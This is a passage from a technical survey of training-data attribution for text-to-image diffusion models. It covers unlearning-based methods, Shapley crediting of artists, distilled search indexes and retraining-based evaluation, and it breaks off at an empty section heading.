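A developer with one finished model can use unlearning, which alters the model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a given example. The obvious procedure is to unlearn each training image separately and measure how much the loss on the query rises. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one unlearning run took about two minutes on an A100, so 400 million runs would take about 1,500 GPU-years. The developer could reuse the altered models for later queries only by storing all 400 million.

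In attribution by unlearning (AbU), Wang and colleagues unlearn the query, as if it had been in the training set, instead of unlearning each training image. They then look for training images that the altered model represents worse. This takes one unlearning run per query, followed by forward passes over the training images.

The unlearning run tries to minimise

$$-\ell(\theta,\hat z)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

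where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters of the trained model. The first term rewards a higher loss on the query. The second is a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the rest of the training set. $F$ is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, with one number per parameter. For MS-COCO, the researchers estimated it from 591,435 gradients, five per photograph, and used it for every query.

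At $\theta_0$ the gradient of the penalty is zero, so the gradient of the whole expression is $-\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_0,\hat z)$. The second derivative is approximately $NF$, because one query adds little curvature compared with $N$ training images. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, therefore gives

$$\theta_{-\hat z}=\theta_0+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_0,\hat z)$$

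with step size $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues apply the step only to the key and value weights of the cross-attention layers, which read the prompt. The score of a training image is the rise in its loss:

$$\tau(z,\hat z)=\ell(\theta_{-\hat z},z)-\ell(\theta_0,z)$$

The last term is the same for every query, so the program can compute it once and store it.

The penalty was essential. Wang and colleagues deleted the 4,000 top-ranked MS-COCO photographs for each query and retrained. When the ranking came from unlearning without the penalty, the query's loss rose by 0.0035, the same as after deleting 4,000 random photographs. With the penalty, it rose by 0.0084 when unlearning could change all weights and by 0.0098 when it could change only the key and value weights. To check whether the unlearning was selective, they also measured how much generated pictures changed. The mean squared error was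 0.093 for the query's prompt and 0.022 for 99 other prompts.

### How the score reduces to an influence function

For a small step, the change in a training image's loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$\tau(z,\hat z)\approx\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_0,z)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_0,\hat z)$$

This is the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian. The formula is symmetric in $z$ and $\hat z$, so their roles can be reversed. To first order, unlearning the query raises a training image's loss by as much as unlearning that image would raise the query's loss.

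The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows what the approximation omits. The model's parameter is 3 and the query is 5, so the query's gradient is −2. With $\alpha=1$ and a curvature of 1, the Newton step moves the parameter by $-2/4$, from 3 to 2.5. The losses on the four numbers then change by −0.875, −0.375, 0.125 and 1.625. Each change is 0.125 higher than the corresponding influence estimate (−1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5). This difference comes from the curvature of each number's own loss, which AbU captures by evaluating the loss and the influence function leaves out. The difference is the same for all four numbers here, so the ranking does not change, but in a neural network it varies between images.

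It also grows with the size of the step. One step was enough for the MS-COCO model, but on customised versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, 100 steps worked much better than one. After a change that large, the symmetry between query and training image no longer follows from the formula. Ko and colleagues independently proposed the reversal in 2024 as the mirrored influence hypothesis, and unlearned the query by plain gradient ascent. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) note that both teams found a significant correlation between the two directions in experiments, but that this doesn't show that the training image caused the output.

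Wang and colleagues also tried D-TRAK's squared norm in place of the loss, which made AbU worse. Deleting the top 1,000 photographs then raised the query's loss by 0.0051, compared with 0.0067 when AbU used the loss. So the squared norm isn't a better target in general, which fits the earlier suggestion that D-TRAK's gains come partly from its curvature matrix.

### AbU+: a better penalty

A diagonal penalty treats every parameter separately. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, but their effects overlap, so the off-diagonal entries of the full matrix are 0.9. The curvature is then 1.9 in the direction that raises both together, but only 0.1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. For a gradient of the same size, a full Newton step would go 19 times as far in the second direction. A step that uses only the diagonal goes equally far in both, so it does more damage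 than necessary to the rest of what the model learned.

AbU+, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the diagonal with EK-FAC. Storage rises from 438 MB to 1.9 GB, but the time per query stays the same because nearly all of it is spent scoring the training images. Deleting the top 4,000 photographs raised the query's loss by 0.0107, compared with 0.0098 with the diagonal, and the pixel difference between the original and regenerated images was about a quarter larger.

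### MUCS: ordinary training as the penalty

The method of Serrà and colleagues, MUCS, needs no curvature matrix. It continues to train a copy of the model on ordinary training images, which protects the rest of its abilities directly, while raising the loss on the query. For each batch the program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ell(\theta,z)\right]-0.2\,\min\left(\ell(\theta,\hat z),\,\ell_{\text{null}}\right)$$

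where $\ell_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of a network with random, untrained weights. Once the query's loss reaches this level on a noise draw, raising it further earns nothing. Unlearning stops when the average reaches 95 per cent of $\ell_{\text{null}}$, so the number of steps depends on how hard the query is to unlearn. With AbU, the user fixes that number in advance.

MUCS also changes the score. With $\ell_1$ for a training image's loss under the original model and $\ell_2$ for its loss under the altered one, both on the same noise draw, the score is the average of

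$$\frac{\ell_2-\ell_1}{\ell_2+\ell_1}$$

over 100 draws. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.33, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as only 0.09. A plain difference would treat them equally, although the first doubles the loss.

Both models and all training images receive the same 100 draws. Suppose one draw gives a loss of 0.10, another gives 0.14, and unlearning adds 0.002 to each. If the two models received different draws, the 0.04 difference between them would hide the effect of unlearning. The noise levels come from the schedule that generated the query, excluding the last 30 per cent of steps, which add only fine detail.

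Serrà and colleagues undid these choices one at a time on MS-COCO, using the same kind of test as for TID, in which chance is 0.5. The full method scored 0.757.

| Change to MUCS | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|
| Separate noise draws | −19.0% |
| Plain loss difference | −5.7% |
| Noise levels as in training | −5.3% |
| Fixed number of steps, no upper limit on the loss | −4.2% |
| Unlearning in whole transformer blocks | −3.3% |

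Separate draws lower the score to about 0.61, which removes more than half of the method's advantage over random deletion. TID also lost accuracy without shared draws, so results from two quite different methods now support this finding. The smaller differences are harder to trust because some could be due to chance in a test of 120 images.

In the same study, AbU scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on three datasets, close to chance, although it had done well in its developers' own retraining tests. Its lists of top images for different queries overlapped by 26 to 40 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random lists. AbU uses plain loss differences, so images whose loss rises easily may rank high for every query. The test may also have put AbU at a disadvantage, because Serrà and colleagues deleted the top images for 20 queries together before retraining, and overlapping lists meant fewer deletions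 in total.

### A separate sweep for every query

An AbU+ query on the 118,287 photographs of MS-COCO takes 2.28 hours on one A100. At the same rate, a query on 400 million images would take about 320 days and cost about $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. These estimates are much too low for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Wang and colleagues needed 16 hours to score about 100,000 LAION images with versions of that model, and at that rate 400 million would take more than seven years. Runtime also depends heavily on implementation. Their 2024 paper reported 20 hours for the MS-COCO sweep that later took 2.28.

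MUCS took 56.5 minutes per query on an H100, with MS-COCO photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels. With 400 million images of that size, each query would take about 130 days.

These times are short compared with the 15 GPU-years for a gradient sweep, but many queries can share one sweep. Unlearning produces a separate altered model for each query, and each model has to process the whole corpus. On MS-COCO, the gradient sweep for DAS took 38.1 hours, about as long as 40 queries with MUCS. Unlearning therefore takes less computing than a shared gradient sweep for a handful of disputed images, but more for hundreds of queries.

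Wang and colleagues consider a full AbU+ run on LAION-400M too computationally demanding. They select 100,000 images that resemble the query and score only those, so an influential image that looks nothing like the query never gets a score.

### Crediting artists and datasets

Scoring whole groups of images, such as everything by one artist, leaves far fewer units to compare. The 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings in ArtBench, for example, come from only 258 artists. Group scores also suit payment better, since the money goes to artists. But adding up per-image scores is a poor way to value a group, because the images' effects on the model interact.

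Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. (This is a different team from those behind DMin and DAS.) Let $v(S)$ be some measure of the quality of a model trained only on the data of the contributors in $S$. With $n$ contributors, the share of contributor $i$ is

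$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value of contributor $i$ is the average improvement from adding $i$, over all orders in which the contributors could join. Suppose two photographers supply similar pictures, and quality is 0 without either, 6 with one and 8 with both. Whoever joins first adds 6 and the other adds 2, so each gets 4. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, which is 8 points here. Payment by the effect of removal would distribute only 4 of those points, because removing either photographer lowers quality by 2.

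An exact calculation for 258 artists would need a model for each of $2^{258}$ subsets. Lin and colleagues sample some of the subsets and fit a weighted linear regression that gives each contributor one score. Even a few hundred full retraining runs would take too long, so they prune the model by deleting its smallest weights, then briefly fine-tune the pruned model on each subset. For the paintings, they pruned a LoRA version of Stable Diffusion from 5.1 million trainable parameters to 2.6 million and fine-tuned it for 200 steps per subset. Across their three datasets, fine-tuning and generating test images took 10.5 to 22.9 minutes per subset, 5.3 to 18.6 times faster than with retraining.

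The shortcut starts from a pruned model that has already learned from every contributor, so a few hundred training steps on the remaining artists' work may not remove what it learned from the excluded ones. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but only for a convex loss and as the number of steps goes to infinity.

SurrogateSHAP, the later method of Lu and colleagues, evaluates a subset of artists without training a model for it. It generates pictures with the original model, using only prompts that name those artists, and measures the quality of the result. It then fits a set of decision trees that predict quality from which artists are included, and calculates the Shapley values exactly from the trees. Unlike a linear regression, the trees can represent interactions between artists. Lu and colleagues used 700 subsets for the ArtBench paintings. At their measured speeds, evaluating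 all 700 would take about 63 days with full fine-tuning, 7 with the pruning method and 5 with SurrogateSHAP.

SurrogateSHAP assumes that the pictures generated for one artist's name would hardly change if the other artists' work had been missing from training. If the model learned brushwork from Van Gogh and uses it in pictures "by Gauguin", the method gives Van Gogh no credit for those pictures. SurrogateSHAP also needs prompts that identify the contributor, but captions scraped from the web often don't do this.

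Both methods measure contributions to properties of the whole model, such as the aesthetic score or diversity of its pictures, so they can't show which artist influenced a particular picture. One could instead measure the pruned models' loss on a single query, and reuse the same models for many queries, but Lin and colleagues tested only properties of the whole model. For the paintings, both teams fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion pretrained on web images. Their scores divide up only the effect of fine-tuning, so an artist gets no credit for work in the original training set.

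Group attribution works best for questions about the whole model that have few possible answers. Lu and colleagues examined a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals. In the images it generated, signs of melanoma had a correlation of 0.21 with signs of the patient's sex, which should have been near zero. SurrogateSHAP attributed most of this correlation to one hospital, whose pictures often contained body hair. When they left that hospital's data out of training, the correlation fell to 0.0005.

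## Training a fast search index from a slow method

A platform can't run a method as slow as AbU+ for every picture it sells. Distillation does the slow work in advance. The developer runs a slow method, the teacher, on a sample of queries, then trains a student network to turn any image into a short vector, called an embedding. The training aims to place each query's embedding closest to those of the training images the teacher would rank highest. A new query then needs only its own embedding and a nearest-neighbour search.

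Researchers use the same idea for language models. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) distils gradient-based rankings into a small text encoder. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains an encoder that can also score groups of examples.

### Known influences from fine-tuned models

An earlier paper on images, *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023), used generated pictures whose sources were partly known, rather than learning from a slow method. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chosen images, called exemplars, which were either one photograph of an object or a handful of pictures in one style. They then generated new pictures of that object or in that style. Each fine-tuning run took six minutes, so they could train more than 18,000 models, from which they generated over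 four million pictures.

To test an image encoder, they mixed the exemplars with a million random LAION images and checked whether a similarity search ranked them in the top ten. They also trained a linear layer on top of each encoder to raise the similarity between a generated picture and its own exemplar, and to lower its similarity to the exemplars of other models. They avoided using LAION images as the wrong answers, because the layer could then have succeeded just by learning to tell the datasets apart. The resulting search tool is GenDataAttribution, one of the methods in the MONTRAGE comparison.

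The table gives the percentage of exemplars in the top ten, before and after tuning, for objects and artists that were not in the layer's training data. DINO is an image encoder trained without labels.

| Generated picture | CLIP | CLIP, tuned | DINO | DINO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object, everyday scene | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| New object, drawn or painted | 28.5 | 44.5 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
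| New artist's style, varied scenes | 23.4 | 31.7 | 21.1 | 24.8 |

Tuning helped throughout, but a control experiment casts doubt on the reason. Wang and colleagues also tuned the encoders on images from the ordinary Stable Diffusion model, without fine-tuning it on the exemplars. They generated these images by describing each real image in the prompt. With training sets of equal size, CLIP's score rose from 0.271 to 0.363 using images from the fine-tuned models and to 0.359 using images from the ordinary one. For DINO, the control gave a little over half of the gain. CLIP therefore mostly learned to match a photograph with a generated variation on it, which doesn't require the photograph to have influenced the generated image.

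There are other reasons to doubt that the results carry over to ordinary training. Fine-tuning used a single exemplar for 125 steps in a row, whereas web-scale training uses a typical image a few times among hundreds of millions of others. A generated picture of the exemplar cat also depends heavily on the cats in the original training set, but the benchmark counts those as wrong answers. When the researchers fine-tuned on up to 1,000 unrelated MS-COCO photographs at once, success on the exemplar benchmark predicted less reliably how well a method found the fine-tuning images. In a later retraining test on MS-COCO, DINO features tuned on exemplars did no better than untuned ones.

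Wang and colleagues used their tuned CLIP features to search all of LAION-400M, with pictures made by Stable Diffusion users as queries. The search returned related images, such as paintings of the Last Supper for a picture of that scene. This showed that a search of this size is practical, but nobody could check whether the returned images had influenced the generated pictures.

### Learning the rankings of AbU+

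By 2025, Wang and colleagues had used AbU+ as the teacher for a fast search index. They generated 5,000 images from MS-COCO captions and used AbU+ to rank training photographs for each one. Ranking all 118,287 photographs for every generated image would have taken more than 10,000 GPU-hours, so they used DINO to select the 10,000 most similar photographs and ranked only those. This produced 50 million ranks in 1,250 GPU-hours on A100s. Ranking the full training set for 110 test queries took another 220 GPU-hours.

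The student starts from frozen encoders. DINO encodes the picture, CLIP's text encoder encodes the caption, and a small network with three layers turns the two results into an embedding of 768 numbers. Let $r_i$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the query and training image $i$, and $\pi_i$ the image's rank divided by the number of candidates, so that the most influential image has a value near 0 and the least influential has 1. The student minimises

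$$-\pi_i\log p_i-(1-\pi_i)\log(1-p_i),\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha r_i+\beta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned along with the network. The loss is smallest when $p_i$ equals $\pi_i$. With $\alpha=-10$ and $\beta=5$, a similarity of 0.9 gives $p_i=0.018$, or about 180th place out of 10,000, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 5,000th place. Sorting by $p_i$ is the same as sorting by similarity, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour index can do the search.

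Several more obvious losses were unsuitable. Training with the squared difference between $p_i$ and $\pi_i$ did not converge well. The researchers suspect that this loss, which others had used on lists of 5 to 100 items, works poorly on lists of 10,000. Another possible reason is that its gradient contains the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is close to zero when a prediction is near 0 or 1, even if the prediction is wrong. A loss that sorts images into ten bins by rank worked about as well as the chosen loss, but it needs a separate similarity for each boundary between bins, which rules out a simple search.

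Training the student to predict AbU+'s scores instead of its ranks worked about as well as ordering the photographs at random. Its mean average precision was 0.009, compared with 0.724 when it learned from ranks. This measure is 1 if the 1,000 photographs that AbU+ ranks highest fill the student's first 1,000 places.

AbU+ needs to rank only about a fifth of each query's candidates, because accuracy falls only mildly until the share drops below that. For a fixed number of ranks, labelling more queries with fewer candidates each works better. The student also benefits from training on some images from outside the preselection. When one in ten of its training examples was a random photograph from the rest of MS-COCO, labelled with the worst possible rank, precision rose from 0.709 to 0.724, but larger shares made it worse.

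### Captions or pictures

Before tuning, CLIP's text features predicted AbU+'s rankings on MS-COCO better than image features from DINO or CLIP did. After tuning, the image features did better than the text features, and combining DINO with text features worked best.

Features that agree better with AbU+ do not always find more influential images. The text features agreed with AbU+ better than untuned DINO did, but in the retraining test, deleting the photographs that untuned DINO ranked highest damaged the query more than deleting those chosen by the text features. AbU+ may therefore give captions too much weight, possibly because it changes only the weights that process the prompt. The loss may then rise most for images with similar captions.

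### Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion v1.4, using images and prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of the model's users' generations. For each query, they used a CLIP index to select 100,000 candidates from LAION-400M, then ranked a random fifth of them with AbU+. The 5,050 queries for training and validation produced 101 million ranks.

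| Step | MS-COCO | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates ranked per training query | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Time per training query | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Ranking for training and validation | 1,250 GPU-hours | 15,150 GPU-hours |
| Ranking for test queries | 220 GPU-hours | 2,100 GPU-hours |
| Training one student | 1 GPU-hour | 6 GPU-hours |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 15,150 hours cost about $30,000, less than an eighth of the $260,000 estimated earlier for a gradient sweep of LAION-400M. Over a million queries, the $30,000 comes to three cents each. Nearly all of it is spent on the teacher, because the student costs almost nothing to train.

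More labels would probably help. On MS-COCO, a few thousand queries captured most of what the student could learn. On Stable Diffusion, accuracy was still rising at 5,000 queries, though more slowly.

Text mattered far more here than on MS-COCO. Students without text features did much worse, even when they combined DINO and CLIP image features. The retrieved images also tended to follow the text of the prompt. For a prompt about a warrior helmet, AbU+ and the student returned helmets rather than faces wearing helmets. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, they returned scenes full of owls, though the generated picture contained none.

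The owls could be a correct answer, since influence doesn't depend on resemblance, but they could equally be a failure of AbU+ on a large model. Only retraining would show which, and retraining Stable Diffusion is too expensive. Wang and colleagues say on their project page that the rankings they treated as ground truth remain hard to verify.

The test was also easier than a real search because the student only had to rank 100,000 preselected candidates. The researchers did not measure how well it would find the same images among all 400 million.

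### TIDE: embeddings from the model's own activations

DINO and CLIP embeddings do not depend on the diffusion model whose output they help to attribute. Liu and colleagues wanted an embedding that depends on what the model has learned, so their student, TIDE, uses the model's internal activations. It passes a noisy version of the image through the diffusion model, adds up the activations after each of the 12 transformer blocks, and pools the result over all positions in the image. A small network then produces a 768-dimensional embedding. The added parts have 3.2 million parameters, about 3 per cent as many as the diffusion model, which stays frozen.

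The teacher is TID, the gradient method that compares how two images affect the model's output. TID makes labelling much easier than AbU+ does, because it needs only one gradient per image and noise draw and can then compare any image with any other. TIDE's training exploits this as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and give them all the same noise draw.
2. Run one forward and backward pass. The forward pass supplies the activations for the embeddings, and the backward pass supplies the gradients for the teacher.
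3. Treat each image in turn as the query, and have TID rank the other 127.
4. Adjust the student so that its similarities reproduce these rankings, then discard the teacher's scores.

Each batch yields about 16,000 scores. If an epoch is one pass through the data, the 50 epochs on MS-COCO produce about 750 million scores, compared with 50 million ranks from AbU+. Each TID score is noisier than the final score used for attribution because it comes from a single draw. On one H100, training the student and embedding the whole training set took 3.8 hours for CIFAR-10, 4.2 for ArtBench and 10 for MS-COCO.

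The loss concentrates on the top of the ranking. For every pair of images, the student is penalised if it puts them in the wrong order, with the weight

$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_k)}\right|$$

where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the teacher's ranks. Swapping the first and second images has a weight of 0.37, and swapping the 100th and 101st has a weight of 0.0003. The loss that Wang and colleagues used in 2025 treats all places alike, although users mostly look at the top.

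But a random batch rarely contains the images that are most influential in the whole corpus. The best of 127 random MS-COCO photographs would on average rank about 920th in the full set, and the best of 127 random LAION images about three millionth. Training therefore includes few direct comparisons between the most influential images for any query, and the student has to learn their order from coarser comparisons. This may be good enough for MS-COCO, where the tests delete more than 2,000 photographs per query. At web scale, a developer would probably have to fill some batches with related images.

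Liu and colleagues trained TIDE only on pairs of training images, so they checked whether it also worked for generated queries. Over the full training set, the Spearman correlation between its ranking and TID's was 0.87 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 on ArtBench and 0.86 on MS-COCO, with 20 queries in each of three runs. These correlations are high, but they cover the whole ranking, so errors at the top barely affect them. If TIDE matched TID's ranking except that it placed the top 100 MS-COCO photographs 10,000 places lower, the correlation would still be above 0.9999. The retraining tests are a better check on the top of the ranking, and in those tests TIDE kept most of TID's accuracy.

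TIDE compares a query with the training images by averaging similarities over 32 shared noise draws, which in principle requires 32 embeddings per training image. Using a single draw changed the results by less than the variation between runs, so one embedding per image may be enough.

### Influential images that look different

Preselection by similarity can miss influential images that don't resemble the query. To measure the effect on MS-COCO, Wang and colleagues ran AbU+ only on the preselected photographs. When they deleted the top 500 or 1,000 and retrained, the query's loss rose by as much as when AbU+ had ranked the whole training set. With 4,000 deletions, it rose by 0.0097, compared with 0.0107 for the full ranking. Preselection seems to miss some influential photographs, but few of the most important ones.

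This is reassuring for MS-COCO but weak evidence for LAION-400M. The 10,000 candidates were 8.5 per cent of MS-COCO, and the same share of LAION-400M would be 34 million images, 340 times as many as the method selected. The Stable Diffusion test can't show which images the search missed, because its candidates came from the same kind of similarity search.

The finished index searches the whole corpus, but its training makes it less likely to recover influential images that the preselection missed. Every random image from outside the preselection gets the worst rank, whether or not it had any influence. The student therefore learns to rank images that look different at the bottom, even though the teacher never ranked them there. TIDE's random batches avoid this problem, but they contain few close contenders.

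### Errors that pass from teacher to student

On Stable Diffusion, AbU+ measured each image's loss with only ten noise draws, but the random errors in its rankings should partly cancel when one student network fits 101 million of them. Systematic errors will not cancel, so if AbU+ favours images with similar captions, or images whose loss rises easily for any query, the student will learn to favour them too.

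AbU+ may be an unreliable teacher, because the original AbU scored close to chance in the retraining tests of Serrà and colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their index inherits its teacher's failures, and cite studies of language models suggesting that influence-based methods may become weaker on very large models. Measuring agreement between student and teacher can't reveal such failures, since a perfect copy of a bad ranking would score 1. A better teacher could replace AbU+, but the developer would have to compute a new set of rankings.

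### Ranks without amounts

Suppose one photograph accounts for most of one generated picture, while 10,000 photographs each contribute a little to another. The student learns from the same labels in both cases, the ranks from first to last, so the index can't distinguish a near copy from a picture with no identifiable source.

The 2023 method did produce percentages. With $s_j$ for the similarity of image $j$ to the query, it assigned each image a share proportional to

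$$\max\left(e^{(s_j-s_{\max})/\tau}-\lambda,\ 0\right)$$

and chose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ so that the shares matched the known exemplars as well as possible. The threshold $\lambda$ sets the shares of dissimilar images to zero. But the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the formula can't express the possibility that nothing in the training set mattered much. They estimate how likely an image is to be one of the exemplars, which is a different quantity from the effect of removing it. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

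### A new model needs a new index

Like stored gradients, the rankings become obsolete when the model changes. Recomputing them with AbU+ as the teacher would take another 15,150 GPU-hours for a model like Stable Diffusion v1.4. The corpus's stored DINO and CLIP features remain valid because they don't depend on the diffusion model, so the small network on top is the only part of the index that needs retraining.

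TIDE has the opposite trade-off. Its labels take little compute to produce, but its inputs are the model's own activations, so every training image has to be run through each new model. Liu and colleagues list transfer between models and datasets as future work. They have tested TIDE only on small models, small images and one variant of diffusion.

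## Testing the results by retraining, and how the methods compare

A list of influential training images can look convincing and still be wrong. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method that Liu and colleagues compared ranked skateboarding photographs at the top, including two methods that only search for similar pictures. They conclude that such agreement is not evidence of a correct attribution. To test an attribution, researchers have to delete the listed images, retrain the model and measure what changed. They do this in three ways, which differ greatly in how many models they require.

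### The cost of an LDS benchmark

The LDS compares a method's predictions with the results of training models on random subsets of the data. For CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each, with different random seeds. Each of the 500 models trained for 80,000 steps, half as long as the full model, so the benchmark took as much training as 250 full models. For ArtBench they used 50 halves and shorter runs, equivalent to about 75 full models. They then estimated each model's loss on 200 generated images with 5,000 noise draws per image, which took 500 million forward passes for CIFAR-10 alone.

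These models don't depend on the method being tested, so once they are trained, a researcher can score any number of methods on any number of queries without further training. This makes the LDS convenient for comparing and tuning methods.

Each half needs several models because training is random. Even exact retraining, which uses one retrained model as the prediction, reached an LDS of only 41.2 on CIFAR-10 and 21.3 on ArtBench.

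A rough calculation shows what these values imply. Let $s^2$ be the variance in the query's loss that comes from the choice of half, and $n^2$ the variance that comes from the randomness of one training run. The correlation between one run and the average of five others is then

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{(s^2+n^2)(s^2+n^2/5)}}$$

If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.41 means that $n^2$ is nearly three times $s^2$, and a value of 0.21 means almost eight times. On ArtBench, randomness in training would then affect the loss on a generated image far more than which half of the artworks is left out.

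Exact retraining is a demanding standard, but a method could score higher. The prediction from a single retraining includes random variation from that run, which a method that predicted the average effect perfectly would avoid. By the same calculation, such a method would score about 63 on ArtBench. Influence functions with EK-FAC scored 16.9 there, which is close to the score of one retraining but may be far from the best possible.

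### Whether influences add up

The LDS predicts the effect of leaving out half of CIFAR-10 by adding up 25,000 scores. The sum is correct only if the images' effects are independent, and the effects of near-duplicates, for example, are not.

Suppose the training set contains two almost identical photographs. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both raises the query's loss by 1. The correct score for each photograph alone is 0, so adding the scores gives the wrong prediction that removing both changes nothing. Scores of 0.5 each give the right prediction for removing both, but wrongly predict a rise when only one is removed. In random halves of the training set, the four combinations of present and absent photographs are about equally common. Across these four cases, scores of 0.5 give a rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual losses, and no other pair of scores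 does better.

Wang and colleagues objected to the LDS for this reason in 2024, noting that neither similarity searches nor their own unlearning method, AbU, produces scores that can be meaningfully added. A cosine similarity doesn't measure an amount of influence, so the sum of thousands of them has no clear meaning. Researchers can still add them up, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues did for CLIP, but the total depends mainly on the thousands of images in the middle of the ranking. A search that found the ten most important images but ordered the rest badly would get a poor LDS.

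### One new model for every query and method

Leave-K-out retraining avoids adding scores, but each retrained model can test only one method on one query. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported results for 14 methods, each with 110 queries and three values of K. That makes 4,620 retrained models, not counting those for the random deletions used for comparison. They used MS-COCO because it is small enough for repeated retraining.

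The test can still give a nearly correct list a low score. If a query depends on five near-copies of one photograph and the method finds four of them, the fifth may be enough for the retrained model to reproduce the query. The test also can't show whether removing a different set of K images would have had a larger effect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test, with five generated images for each combination of dataset and deletion size. They deleted the top 2 or 10 per cent of the training images as ranked by each method. The query's loss rose more with rankings from influence functions with EK-FAC than with those from TRAK or D-TRAK. This agrees with their LDS results, though five images per combination is a small sample.

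### Regenerating the query from the same noise

The third test relies on seed consistency, the tendency of separately trained diffusion models to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. When Serrà and colleagues retrained models after deleting a random 40 per cent of the data, the same noise still produced very similar pictures.

Liu and colleagues run the test as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data and generate 20 pictures.
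2. For each picture, take the 2 per cent of training images that the method ranks highest.
3. Delete all 20 lists at once and retrain from scratch with the same random seed.
4. Generate the 20 pictures again from the same noise and measure how similar they are to the originals.
5. Do the same with random lists, and compare the two sets of similarities.

The test score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which earlier sections quoted for TID and MUCS. Each picture made after the method's deletions is paired with each picture made after random deletions, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the method's picture is less similar to its original. For example, if the similarities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 after the method's deletions and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 after random ones, the method's value is lower in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

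Liu and colleagues repeat this with six seeds and average the AUC over four similarity measures. For each method and dataset, they need six retrained models to test 120 queries, while leave-K-out retraining would need 120 models. With seven methods and three datasets, the comparison takes 126 retrained models, plus 18 originals and 18 models for random deletion.

Twenty random lists of 2 per cent together cover a third of the training set, so each query's own list is a small part of what is removed, and a picture may change because of images chosen for a different query. Methods whose lists overlap more are also at a disadvantage, because they remove fewer images in total. On ArtBench, random selection removed 16,589 images, while the CLIP search removed only 10,349 because many of the same images appeared in several lists.

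The AUC also depends on the share of images deleted. For TIDE on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.784 to 0.938 when the size of each list increased from 1 to 5 per cent of the training set.

### Results on MS-COCO

The table shows Wang and colleagues' leave-K-out results for five methods and random deletion. The tuned index is the fast search they trained on rankings from AbU+. The rise in the query's loss is in thousandths and the squared pixel difference is in hundredths. Higher values are better for both.

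| Method | Time per query | Storage | Loss rise, 500 deleted | Loss rise, 1,000 deleted | Loss rise, 4,000 deleted | Pixel difference, 4,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | | | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 4.05 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 5.77 | 7.05 | 4.75 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 | 7.82 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 | 7.54 |
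| DINO similarity | 11.6 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 | 5.88 |
| Tuned index | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 | 6.27 |

Random deletion raises the loss by about 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 photographs are deleted, so the missing photographs can't be the cause. The loss probably rises because the original model generated the query and any other model represents it slightly less well. Only the rise above 3.5 measures the quality of an attribution. With 4,000 deletions, this excess is 7.2 for AbU+, 6.1 for D-TRAK, 5.9 for the tuned index, 4.6 for DINO and 3.6 for TRAK. The index therefore keeps about four fifths of the advantage that its teacher, AbU+, has over random deletion, and it runs about 440,000 times as fast.

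DINO doesn't use the diffusion model at all, yet at 4,000 deletions it outperforms TRAK, which uses the model's gradients. TRAK does better at 500 deletions, and at 1,000 the difference is smaller than the standard errors. TRAK's gradients may be better than DINO at identifying the few most influential photographs but worse at ranking the next few thousand.

TRAK may also have been at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues ran its official implementation, whose developers recommend no damping, but ran D-TRAK with the damping value its developers had found to work best. TRAK did much better with tuned damping in the LDS tests. The result is a reason to avoid TRAK's default settings, but it provides little evidence about influence functions in general.

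The times per query exclude work done in advance, such as the gradient sweep for TRAK and D-TRAK and the 1,250 GPU-hours of rankings for the tuned index. Even without that work, D-TRAK takes longer to attribute an image than the 21.5 seconds the model takes to generate it. Its stored gradients also take up more space than the 19 GB of training images.

### Results on three datasets

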